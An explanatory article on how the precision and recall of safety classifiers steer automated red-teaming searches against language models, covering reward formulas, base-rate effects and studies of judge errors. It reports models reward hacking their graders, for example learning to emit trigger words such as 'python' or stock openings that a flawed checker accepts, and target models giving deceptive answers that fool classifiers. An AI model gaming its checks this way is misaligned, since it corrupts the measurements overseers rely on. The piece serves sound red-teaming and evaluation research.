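# Precision and recall in safety classifiers that guide adversarial search

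## How a classifier steers a search for harmful behaviour

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before they do damage. People first red-teamed AI models by hand, writing inputs and reading the responses. In automated red teaming, a search procedure proposes inputs to the AI model under test (the target model), and a classifier decides whether each response shows the harmful behaviour the testers are looking for. The classifier may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large language model given a grading prompt. A positive verdict is called a flag.

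Using a classifier to judge answers makes it possible to try hundreds of thousands of inputs, far more than a team of human readers could manage. The search moves towards inputs whose answers the classifier flags as harmful, even if the classifier is wrong. A classifier that flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones therefore changes which inputs the search tries next.

The method in its present form dates from February 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions for another. The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a smaller model, the classifier, judged whether its replies were offensive. They also used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to increase the classifier's output. Because classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate, they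 advised using one with many false positives only to select candidates for people or other classifiers to check. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI warned that an attacking model rewarded by an automated grader can succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader, when only weaknesses in the target are useful to the testers. They called this an open problem. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the correctness of the reward their main subject in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*.

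### The search loop

Each pass through the loop has four steps. The search proposes an input, and the target model answers it. The classifier then scores the answer, often together with the input, and returns either a yes-or-no label or a number, such as the probability that the answer is harmful. Finally, the search keeps, copies or reinforces the inputs that scored well and proposes new ones based on them. The number that the search is designed to raise is called the reward, and searches differ mostly in how they use it.

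A classifier steers the search least in repeated sampling. In their simplest experiment, Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions, ran the chatbot on all of them and kept the 18,444 (3.7%) whose replies the classifier flagged. The classifier's verdicts did not affect later questions, so a false positive only added a bad item to the collection. Even so, giving each prompt more attempts makes a false positive more likely. In one test in *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) let the target answer each prompt four times and counted the prompt as a success if the classifier flagged any answer. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a prompt that draws four harmless answers has almost an 8% chance of counting as a success.

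A search uses feedback once high-scoring inputs influence later ones. Perez and colleagues used questions from their first batch as examples in the prompt for generating more, choosing each with a probability proportional to e raised to ten times its score. A question with a score of 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.

Evolutionary search makes this systematic by keeping an archive of prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* arranges the archive as a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt per cell. At each step, the search draws a prompt from the archive and has a language model rewrite it for another cell. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in that cell. The cell keeps the prompt whose answer the judge finds more harmful. After 2,000 steps against Llama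 2-chat 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, GPT-4 classed the answers to about 92% of the hundred prompts in the archive as unsafe. A judge's mistake has a longer-lasting effect here than in repeated sampling, because the wrongly favoured prompt stays in its cell until another beats it, and until then the search can rewrite it for other cells.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model that writes the inputs. When Perez and colleagues did this, the share of flagged replies rose from 3.7% to over 40% in their most aggressive setting, and 78% of the questions contained the same word. Several searches from 2026, among them *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) and the one at the Commonwealth Bank, use a variant that scores each candidate relative to a group. In each round Liu and colleagues drew four goals and had the attacking model write twelve attacks for each. An attack's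 reward lay between 0 and 1, and what the training step used was its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + 0.1)

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. Liu and colleagues used graded rewards, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow with a yes-or-no reward. If the classifier flags one attack of the twelve, the mean is 0.083 and the standard deviation about 0.28. The flagged attack gets an advantage of about 2.4 and each of the others about −0.2. If all twelve attacks receive the same reward (a silent group), every advantage is zero and the search gains no information from the comparison. The formula doesn't account for whether a flag is correct, so one false flag in a group of twelve pushes the attacking model towards that attack as strongly as one true flag would.

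### Filter, meter and reward

The same classifier can do three jobs, and doing well at one is weak evidence that it will do well at another. One job is to filter what passes between a deployed model and its users. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, can screen both users' requests and the model's responses. Each mistake by a filter either withholds a harmless answer from the user or lets a harmful one through.

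When testers use the classifier to measure results, they usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that the classifier counts as achieved. The classifier's mistakes bias that figure, but testers can estimate the bias by labelling a sample by hand. Samvelyan and colleagues did so for 100 pairs of prompt and response. Four of them judged 70% of the attacks successful on average, compared with 77% for Llama Guard and 66% for GPT-4. Llama Guard agreed with the human annotators 78% of the time, which is respectable for a measurement tool, given that the annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time.

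Llama Guard worked less well as a reward than the judge that compares two answers. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues removed that judge and used Llama Guard's probability to decide which prompt kept its cell. The success rate was higher than with the judge when measured by Llama Guard but lower when measured by GPT-4, and the researchers also thought the prompts were poorer when they read them. They interpreted this as overfitting to Llama Guard's scores, a case of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without achieving what it stands for). GPT-4 is also a fallible classifier, so the gap does not give the exact number of false successes. But neither version of the search used GPT-4's classifications to select prompts, so its measurement is the more reliable of the two.

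A classifier's score can be treated as the true harm of a response plus an error. A classifier used only for measurement averages those errors over responses that were not selected for the scores it gave them. A search selects the responses with the highest scores, which can be high because the harm is large or because the error is. Over many rounds of selection, any error that the search can reliably reproduce becomes more common. Such an error has to be tied to some feature of the response, because the search can't exploit a random error that disappears when the response is scored again. Selection has the opposite effect on misses. A kind of harm that the classifier overlooks earns no reward, so the search produces less of it.

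Ordinary users do not search for a filter's errors, but some hostile users do. A person who tries one variant after another until something passes is running a search, and the filter's verdict is part of that search's reward.

Many studies use the same classifier to reward the attacking model and to measure its success, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) trained its attacking model on the probability given by Llama Guard 2, and counted an attack as successful when that probability was above 0.5. Beutel and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API in much the same way in their experiments on unsafe content. In those experiments, an attacking model trained with plain reinforcement learning had a success rate of 96%, compared with 1% for an untrained one. Its success rate was zero when measured against the specific goal each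 attack was meant to pursue. This doesn't show that the responses were harmless, because this version wasn't rewarded for pursuing those goals, but it does show that a model can score 96% on the classifier without meeting any of them.

Human checks give some idea of how much a classifier can overstate a search's success. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that draw out help with cyberattacks, using an automated judge modelled on the CyberSecEval benchmark to guide the search. CyberSecEval then classed every prompt in the final archives as a success, but human experts put the rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller target models and at 80% for the two larger ones. These figures come from a single run, but the experts' rate was lower than CyberSecEval's for all four models.

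A search can use one classifier as its reward and another to measure its success. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) rewarded their attacking model with the verdicts of a language-model judge. For goals that were not in the training set, they measured success with rule-based detectors from garak, an open-source tool for probing language models. Training raised the average success rate from 34% to 85% on the familiar goals, as scored by a judge, but only from 21% to 29% on the unfamiliar goals, as scored by the detectors. Part of that difference arises because new goals are harder, so an overly lenient judge cannot explain all of it. An earlier trial by the same team gives stronger evidence of how the reward affects the search. It used a garak detector directly as the reward and produced simpler attacks and more reward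 hacking than the later runs, though training on only one goal at a time may have contributed.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four quantities describe how a classifier errs during a search. Recall is the share of truly harmful responses it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses, the search's supposed successes, that are truly harmful. The base rate is the share of truly harmful responses among all the candidates the search produces, so it is a property of the search rather than the classifier.

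Most classifiers return a number, and every response that scores above a set threshold is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more responses, both harmful and harmless, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise. Perez and colleagues recommended a lower threshold as one way to miss fewer failures.

Suppose a search has produced 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The testers can run their classifier at either of two thresholds. The lower threshold, setting A, has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. The higher threshold, setting B, has a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.001.

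| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged (of 10) | 9 | 5 |
| Harmless responses flagged (of 9,990) | about 200 | about 10 |
| Precision in the search | about 4% | about 33% |
| Precision on a test set that is half harmful | 97.8% | 99.8% |

Setting A finds nearly all the failures, but a tester would have to read about 23 flagged responses for each real one. With setting B, one-third of the flagged responses are real failures, but the classifier misses half of all failures. The bottom row shows neither weakness. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless responses, setting A correctly flags 4,500 and wrongly flags 100, while setting B correctly flags 2,500 and wrongly flags 5. Someone who looked only at precision on that test set would think both settings were excellent and the choice between them unimportant.

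The classifier is the same in both rows, with the same recall and the same false-positive rate. What differs is the supply of harmless responses on which it can go wrong. In general,

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate largely determines the denominator of precision. Most of setting A's flags are correct only if the base rate is above about 2.2%. For setting B, the base rate needs to be above only about 0.2%. Precision reported without a base rate is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier will perform in a search. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, at least while the responses stay similar.

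People use "permissive" and "strict" in opposite senses for content filters and for classifiers that guide a search. A permissive filter flags too rarely and lets too much through, whereas a permissive search classifier flags too often and counts too many attempts as successes. Lowering the same threshold therefore makes a filter stricter but a search reward more permissive. Here the words have their search sense, so setting A is permissive and setting B is strict.

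The share of responses that a classifier flags can differ substantially from the base rate, which is the share that are truly harmful. In the study by Perez and colleagues, the classifier flagged 18,444 of the half million replies. If it had the error rates of setting A, about 9,600 replies would be truly harmful, and more than half of the flags would be false. With the error rates of setting B, about 36,000 replies would be harmful, and over 97% of the flags would be right. Both sets of error rates are hypothetical, but they show that two chatbots could produce the same number of flags even if one were almost four times as offensive as the other.

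Differences in base rate can also distort published comparisons of classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested several possible replacements for their judge on recorded attacks. Jev, a commercial model, had a precision of 98.9%, and Laya, a much smaller open-weight model that they had trained for the task, had 80.7%. But the rates of agreement, precision and recall that they report are consistent only if about 57% of Jev's test cases were successful attacks and about 21% of Laya's. If 57% of Laya's cases had also been successful attacks and its error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 95%, so most of the gap comes from the difference in base rate. The labels were also verdicts from the existing judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and some of its verdicts were wrong. One author's manual review confirmed 274 cases in which it had wrongly counted an attack as successful.

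The base rate also changes during a search. If a search guided by setting A gets better at finding real failures and the base rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, precision rises from about 4% to about 70% with no change to the classifier. This optimistic estimate assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.02, but testers measure that rate on unselected harmless responses. After fifty rounds of selection, the harmless responses that remain come from high-scoring inputs, and the classifier may wrongly flag far more than 2% of them.

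## When the classifier flags too much

A permissive classifier flags some harmless responses, and the search keeps whatever the classifier flags. When the target rarely fails, false flags are easier to find than real failures. The search therefore moves towards false flags, and a growing share of its reported successes are not failures of the target.

Classifiers often flag many harmless responses. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared three automatic evaluators with human experts on 200 responses, 90 of which the experts judged harmful. The evaluator from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, only looks for stock refusal phrases. It flagged 55 of the 110 harmless responses and 40 of the 90 harmful ones, so the responses it flagged were slightly less likely to be harmful than those it didn't. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark,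 is a language model trained to judge responses, and it wrongly flagged 40 of the 110. The paper's own evaluator, which adds checks for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy, wrongly flagged 11. That is a false-positive rate of 10%, five times that of the permissive setting A.

Language-model judges seem particularly prone to this error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that reward language models during training, mostly on mathematics and code. Checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, whereas language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. One judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Judging correctness is different from judging harm, so the tendency may not carry over to safety classifiers.

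The search is designed to keep whatever the classifier flags, unless a person reviews the flags first. It is less certain whether false flags are easier to find than real failures, because that depends on the target, the classifier and the kind of error.

### False successes from repetition alone

A search doesn't have to learn anything to accumulate false flags. Take a target that never fails and a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.001 whose errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one flag in N attempts is

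1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

If a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 1% for 10 attempts, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. If a search made 1,000 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, the reported attack success rate would be about 63% even if the target never produced a harmful answer. Keeping the reported rate below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000.

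In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argued that false positives can bias comparisons between published attacks. Some attacks optimise one prompt and test it once, while others test many responses until the classifier flags one. Each response is another chance for a false positive, so comparing success rates favours the second kind of attack even if neither works. They advised researchers to account for the false-positive rate when judging whether such results are significant, and to check flagged responses by hand where they can.

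The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the responses to one goal in ten and none of the responses to the other nine. Its average false-positive rate is still 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts per goal the false success rate is only about 10%. Real classifiers probably lie between these cases, since some subjects are harder to judge than others. To correct a success rate, the tester therefore needs to know both the average false-positive rate and how the errors are spread across goals.

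Most targets do fail sometimes, and then true and false flags compete to come first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this race for tasks in which a language model makes several attempts and an imperfect checker accepts or rejects each one. The algebra is the same if "harmful" replaces "correct". Let p be the chance that an attempt draws a harmful response, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. An attempt then draws a true flag with probability rp and a flag of either kind with probability s = rp + f(1 − p). A search that stops at its first flag ends on a real failure within N attempts with probability

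(rp ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches rp ÷ s, which is the classifier's precision on that goal. More attempts can't raise the share of real successes above that precision. When N is small, false positives have little effect, because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that they lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate.

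Setting B, the stricter of the two thresholds, shows both regimes. With a base rate of 0.1%, a search of 100 attempts finds a real failure for 4.7% of goals, compared with 4.9% for a classifier with the same recall and no false positives. After 1,000 attempts, the search has stopped on a real failure for 26% of goals and on a false positive for 52%, and it has found nothing for the remaining 22%. In a short pilot, a tester would have seen little loss from the false positives.

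Flags that come late in a search deserve less trust than early ones, even when each attempt is independent of the others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming tasks, where tests sometimes pass faulty code, and attributed it to selection. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are the hard ones, on which a pass is more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for mathematics problems. If the first accepted answer comes at attempt N, the problem's acceptance rate is roughly 1/N, and the estimated chance that the answer is wrong grows in proportion to N. When human experts re-marked a sample of accepted answers, the share of false ones rose with the number of attempts needed.

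The effect can be large in red teaming. Suppose that half the goals are soft, with a 5% chance of a real failure at each attempt, and half are so well defended that the target never fails. The classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. If we look only at each goal's first flag, about 5% of the flags in the first ten attempts are false, compared with about 98% of those between attempts 101 and 1,000. The late flags are mostly false because almost all the soft goals have already been flagged by then. Logs usually include the attempt number, so testers with little time for checking could start with the late flags.

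A search that runs all its attempts and keeps the highest-scoring response has the same problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that on hard prompts, the chance of choosing and accepting a bad response rises with the number of samples. If the number of good responses stays fixed, each additional bad response is another chance for a mistakenly high score.

### Errors that a search can learn to produce

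Repetition alone accumulates false flags at a constant rate. The rate rises only if the search can learn to cause the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends on nothing about the response except whether the response is truly correct. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training. A systematic error depends on some property of the query or the response, such as a keyword, so its rate can change as the model learns to produce or avoid that property. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable only if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

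Random errors weaken the classifier's signal, whose strength is proportional to the gap between recall and false-positive rate. The signal still favors harmful responses as long as the classifier flags them more often than harmless ones. Exploitable errors also let the search succeed by eliciting harmless responses that the classifier wrongly flags, which may be easier than eliciting harmful ones.

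Egashira and colleagues separated the two experimentally. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose right answers they knew, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. In some runs it accepted a randomly chosen share of wrong answers. In others it accepted any response that contained a certain word. Training lasted 500 steps, with 256 responses per step in groups of four. The table gives the share of new problems the models answered correctly after training. Before training, the two models answered 21% and 16% correctly.

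| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three percentage points. With the trigger word "python", the model lost its ability to do the task. It began to write something like computer code followed by an invented output, and gave that as its answer, rather than just adding the word to an otherwise sound calculation. With "Certainly", it put the word first and then mostly reasoned correctly, so its performance levelled off lower but didn't collapse. The pattern held over three random seeds and in a model with 32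 billion parameters.

Egashira and colleagues then tested dozens of three-word phrases as triggers to find what decides the outcome. For each phrase they calculated a conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would have under a correct checker. A negative value means responses with the phrase tend to be worse than their group. The phrase "reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. When the checker rewarded it, accuracy fell to 2% because the model learned to repeat the prompt and give no answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.14) but occurred in only 5.9% of responses, and accuracy reached 89% because training on real successes made the phrase rarer before the false reward could make it common.

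The false-positive rate at the start of training therefore did not predict the damage. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. When the researchers halved that range by accepting only answers on one side of the right one, the initial false-positive rate fell but the final accuracy was worse.

Systematic errors in the checker matter only if the search finds them, and some did little harm. When the checker accepted any response within a set length range, the models mostly failed to hit that range reliably, and the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the base model had no effect on it. These cases contradict the general claim that false flags are easier to reach than real successes.

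Models are also much less likely to exploit a trigger that is rewarded unreliably. When the checker accepted responses with "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training went nearly as well as with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but Egashira and colleagues define that quantity using the correct rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. A simpler explanation is that correct answers were always rewarded, so a model that was getting better at arithmetic could soon get more reward by answering correctly than by triggering the error.

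These results all come from reasoning tasks, and they may not apply to red teaming for two reasons. First, the arithmetic model wrote the text that the checker read, whereas an attacking model writes only the input and must get the target to produce the trigger. This should put many triggers out of reach. The second difference increases the risk. When the target almost never fails, an attacking model has no reliable way to earn reward from real failures, so a trigger that works half the time, or even one time in twenty, may be its best source of reward. The reassuring result for unreliable triggers is therefore the least likely to carry over to a well-defended target.

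Errors that nobody planted have similar effects, at least in reasoning tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a judge sometimes accepted empty answers. Five of ten training runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, and the behaviour had set in within about 170 steps. The judge and the task were the same in all ten runs, so whether the model found the flaw depended on chance. After the researchers retrained the judge to reject the kinds of output that the models had found, none of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets recurred, which is good evidence that the false positives had caused them.

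However, in work by Zhang and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also cover, the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps of training. The tests for a set of programming tasks accepted 15.3% of samples that stricter tests rejected, though only about half of those samples proved wrong on inspection. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the model exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps. A short trial run could easily have missed the ones that took longer to exploit.

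People make exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, retells a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Human review of flags is the usual remedy in red teaming, and it should work better there because the reviewers' verdicts normally aren't used to reward the search. If they are, the search can learn to exploit the reviewers' errors.

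### Effects on the search

Many searches stop working on a goal once they count it as achieved, so a false flag can end the search before it finds a real failure. In the example with setting B, the search found real failures on 26% of goals, but it would have found them on 39% if someone had discarded each false flag and let the search continue to 1,000 attempts. The argument often made for a permissive classifier, that it misses little and people can sort out the errors later, is sound if the search runs to the end regardless of flags, but much weaker if a flag stops the search.

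In an evolutionary search, false finds fill the archive from which new candidates come. With setting A and a base rate of 0.1%, a search that picks prompts from the archive at random spends 96% of its effort rewriting prompts that never worked. If the classifier's errors are random, these rewrites are no more likely to be flagged than fresh prompts, so the search wastes effort but does not drift toward false finds. If the errors are exploitable, the rewrites keep whatever triggered the classifier and are flagged more often than their competitors, so their share of the archive grows.

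The final effect is a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning concentrates on whatever earns reward most reliably, and an exploitable false positive can earn it every time. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a judge accepted certain stock openings to an answer, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became one such phrase. At that point the classifier's score is close to perfect, and the search has stopped learning because no group provides a training signal. Uniformity does not prove that the flags are false, because a search can also repeat one real weakness. It is still a good reason to read some of the responses, and a few are usually enough when they are all alike.

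### Human labels on red-teaming responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from researchers in Munich and Montréal, tests much of this argument on red teaming itself. The researchers used 100 randomly chosen harmful requests from HarmBench's test set to run five attacks on four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B.

The attacks differ in how they use a judge. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. GCG-REINFORCE includes the judge's verdict in its optimisation objective. The researchers class the other three (direct prompting, GCG and PAIR) as independent of the judge, although they describe PAIR as revising prompts using a safety judge's feedback.

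StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored all the responses, and people then labelled only those it flagged. They rated each from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, the researchers labelled 2,370 and paid workers labelled the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels on whether a response was harmful.

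For these labels, the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total and 5,205 is 78%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that responses become fewer as the rating rises from 1 to 5, which fits a harmless majority. If so, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false. If the counts are wrong instead, only about one in five were. Either figure describes this particular mixture of attacks and targets, because the researchers made sure that each combination supplied at least 105 responses.

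They then tested four other judges on the labelled responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. For one test, they balanced the data so that half the responses from every attack and target were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On directly prompted responses, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

A badly placed threshold could produce results like that, so the researchers also measured how well the judges rank responses. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5, and moving the threshold can't fix a random ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending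 on the attack. It was lowest for GCG-REINFORCE, the search that optimised a judge's verdict. This is consistent with the argument about exploitable errors, but the result covers only one judge and one target model.

The near-chance results partly reflect how the researchers chose the responses. If a search produces 10,000 responses, and a judge correctly classifies 9,000 plain refusals but is right only half the time on the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 95%. StrongREJECT's filter removed most of the easy refusals, and the harmless responses that remained were ones it had wrongly flagged as harmful. The study therefore shows how poorly the four judges re-check StrongREJECT's flags, not how well they would separate harmful from harmless responses across everything a search produces. It also doesn't measure StrongREJECT's recall, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't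 flag. All four judges date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

The researchers also found that human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks were optimised, and they suggest that the attacks may be fitting noise in the judges. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. If a search were exploiting the judges, their scores should have risen while the human ratings stayed flat, but the judges' scores showed no consistent rise either. The labels also cover only flagged responses, so an attack could raise the share of responses flagged from 1% to 50% and the average rating need not change. The researchers also offer a less alarming explanation, that optimisation makes a target less likely to refuse but does not make its answers more harmful once it complies.

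Their clearest result is that accounting for the judge's false positives changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but it fell from first to last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. An attack that makes thousands of attempts has the most chances to be falsely flagged as successful, so its flags should be the least reliable.

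Multiplying by precision is the right correction when each success is based on a single flag. The chance that at least one flag is correct is higher when a search has collected several flagged responses to the same request. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, that chance is 22% for one flag, 53% for three and 92% for ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success. The gain is smaller when one feature of the request causes all the false flags, because the errors are then not independent.

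A panel of judges helps less than one might hope. On several of the 100 requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels. The filter may explain some of that agreement, because it selected responses likely to mislead judges of this type. But Gupta and Joshi report a similar result in a setting other than red teaming, where the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones. If a search exploits an error that the whole panel shares, a unanimous verdict offers little protection.

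Other work confirms that the choice of judge can change a comparison. Beyer and colleagues ran HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million responses and found that the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between target models. A difference of that size between two attacks may therefore come from the judge alone, although the results can't establish which judge is wrong without human labels.

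### What counts as a false flag

The studies use "harmless" in different ways. The hardest case is a response that complies with a harmful request but gets the content wrong. The target may invent a procedure, write code that does not run or wander off the subject. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed willingness to comply and ignored accuracy, so they could count such a response as harmful. Mei and colleagues counted it as a false positive. In one of their examples, the target answers a question about a dangerous mixture with a confident but incorrect figure. HarmBench's classifier counts this as a success, but Mei and colleagues' evaluator does not.

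The choice of evaluator has a large effect on results. On the extra set of requests that Mei and colleagues wrote to test for invented content, one attack on Vicuna 7B had a success rate of 65% according to HarmBench's classifier and 23% according to their stricter evaluator. The stricter evaluator lost little recall in the comparison with human experts, finding 68 of the 90 harmful responses where HarmBench's classifier found 70. However, the test favoured the stricter evaluator, because half the responses came from Mei and colleagues' own dataset and they had built the evaluator around the idea of harm they were defending.

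Both definitions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Mei and colleagues want to know how much real damage an attack could do, and an unworkable recipe does little. Beyer and colleagues argue that red-teaming data should measure how hard it is to make a model depart from its intended behaviour. By that standard, a model that tries to help with a harmful request has failed even if it doesn't know enough to succeed, and a more knowledgeable model with the same weakness would be dangerous. Compliance is the better definition for testing a safeguard, but accuracy also matters when estimating the risk from a particular model.

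Testers need to decide before the search begins whether to reward compliance or usable content. If they care about usable content but reward compliance, every useless answer that complies is a false positive the search can exploit. Such answers may also be easier to get than useful ones, because some attacks garble the prompt and so degrade the response, as Mei and colleagues note. Target models can also fool safety classifiers with deceptive answers that sound harmful, as in work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A judge that can't check facts can't distinguish those answers from real help.

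Partial compliance raises a similar difficulty. The labellers gave a 3, which counted as harmful, to a response with some relevant information and significant caveats. They gave a 2, which did not count as harmful, to one that engaged with the request but gave incomplete information or changed the subject. Two careful readers could disagree about which score an answer should get. Moving the threshold for harmful by one point would change the measured precision of every judge in the study on the same responses.

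A classifier can also flag a response that breaks a different rule from the one being tested. If the target responds with an insult during a search for leaks of private data, the target has failed, but flagging the response is a false positive for that search. In an extreme case, the attacking model of Beutel and colleagues scored well on general unsafe content but met none of its specific goals. The judge in the bank's study also credited some attacks with goals they had not met.

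A classifier might flag 100 responses, of which 30 break the intended rule, 50 break some other rule and 20 are harmless. Its precision is 80% if any violation counts and 30% if only violations of the intended rule do. Rewarding all 80 violations equally would draw the search towards whichever rule is easiest to break, and the search could stop testing the intended rule while its success rate kept rising. The other 50 violations are still worth recording, and a classifier that reports which rule each response breaks lets testers do so without rewarding the search for them.

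## When the classifier flags too little

A strict classifier misses some harmful responses, and the search gives each of them the same reward as a refusal. These misses are harder to find than false flags, because a reviewer can read and discard a false flag but has no reason to open one particular response among thousands of unflagged ones. Under setting B, the stricter of the two example thresholds, the classifier leaves 9,985 of 10,000 candidates unflagged, and five of those are harmful. Its "harmless" verdicts are therefore right 99.95% of the time, even though it has missed half of the harmful candidates.

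### How a miss redirects the search

If the classifier misses a harmful answer during repeated sampling, the testers lose only that finding. In an evolutionary search, they also lose any findings the search might have made by building on the prompt behind that answer, because a prompt whose answer scores low does not enter the archive and so the search never rewrites it.

When the classifier misses a successful attack, reinforcement learning can train the attacker to avoid it. Suppose four attacks in a group of twelve draw harmful responses and the classifier flags three of them. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues used, which adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, the three flagged attacks each get an advantage of about 1.4 (0.75 ÷ 0.53), and the other nine each get about −0.47 (−0.25 ÷ 0.53). Those nine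 include the fourth successful attack, so training discourages it as strongly as an attack that drew a flat refusal. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal behaviour of group-based training, which reinforces whatever the checker accepts and suppresses whatever it rejects. The paper's own method learns only from rejections, on the grounds that failing a test is strong evidence of a wrong answer. That works for computer code, but a low-recall safety classifier often fails to flag the few harmful responses that the search is meant to find.

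Training suppresses a missed attack only when the classifier flags another attack in the same group. If the classifier flags none of the twelve attacks, the group provides no training signal. The search can therefore keep producing a kind of failure that the classifier overlooks while the classifier flags few attacks, then stop producing it once the classifier flags more.

Over many rounds, whether the search keeps an attack depends on how often that attack earns a reward. Suppose one style of attack causes a familiar kind of failure in 5% of attempts, and the classifier flags 90% of those failures. Another style causes an unfamiliar kind in 40% of attempts, but the classifier flags only 5% of them. The first style earns a reward in 4.5% of attempts and the second in 2%. A search that follows the reward will settle on the first style, although the second makes the target fail eight times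 as often.

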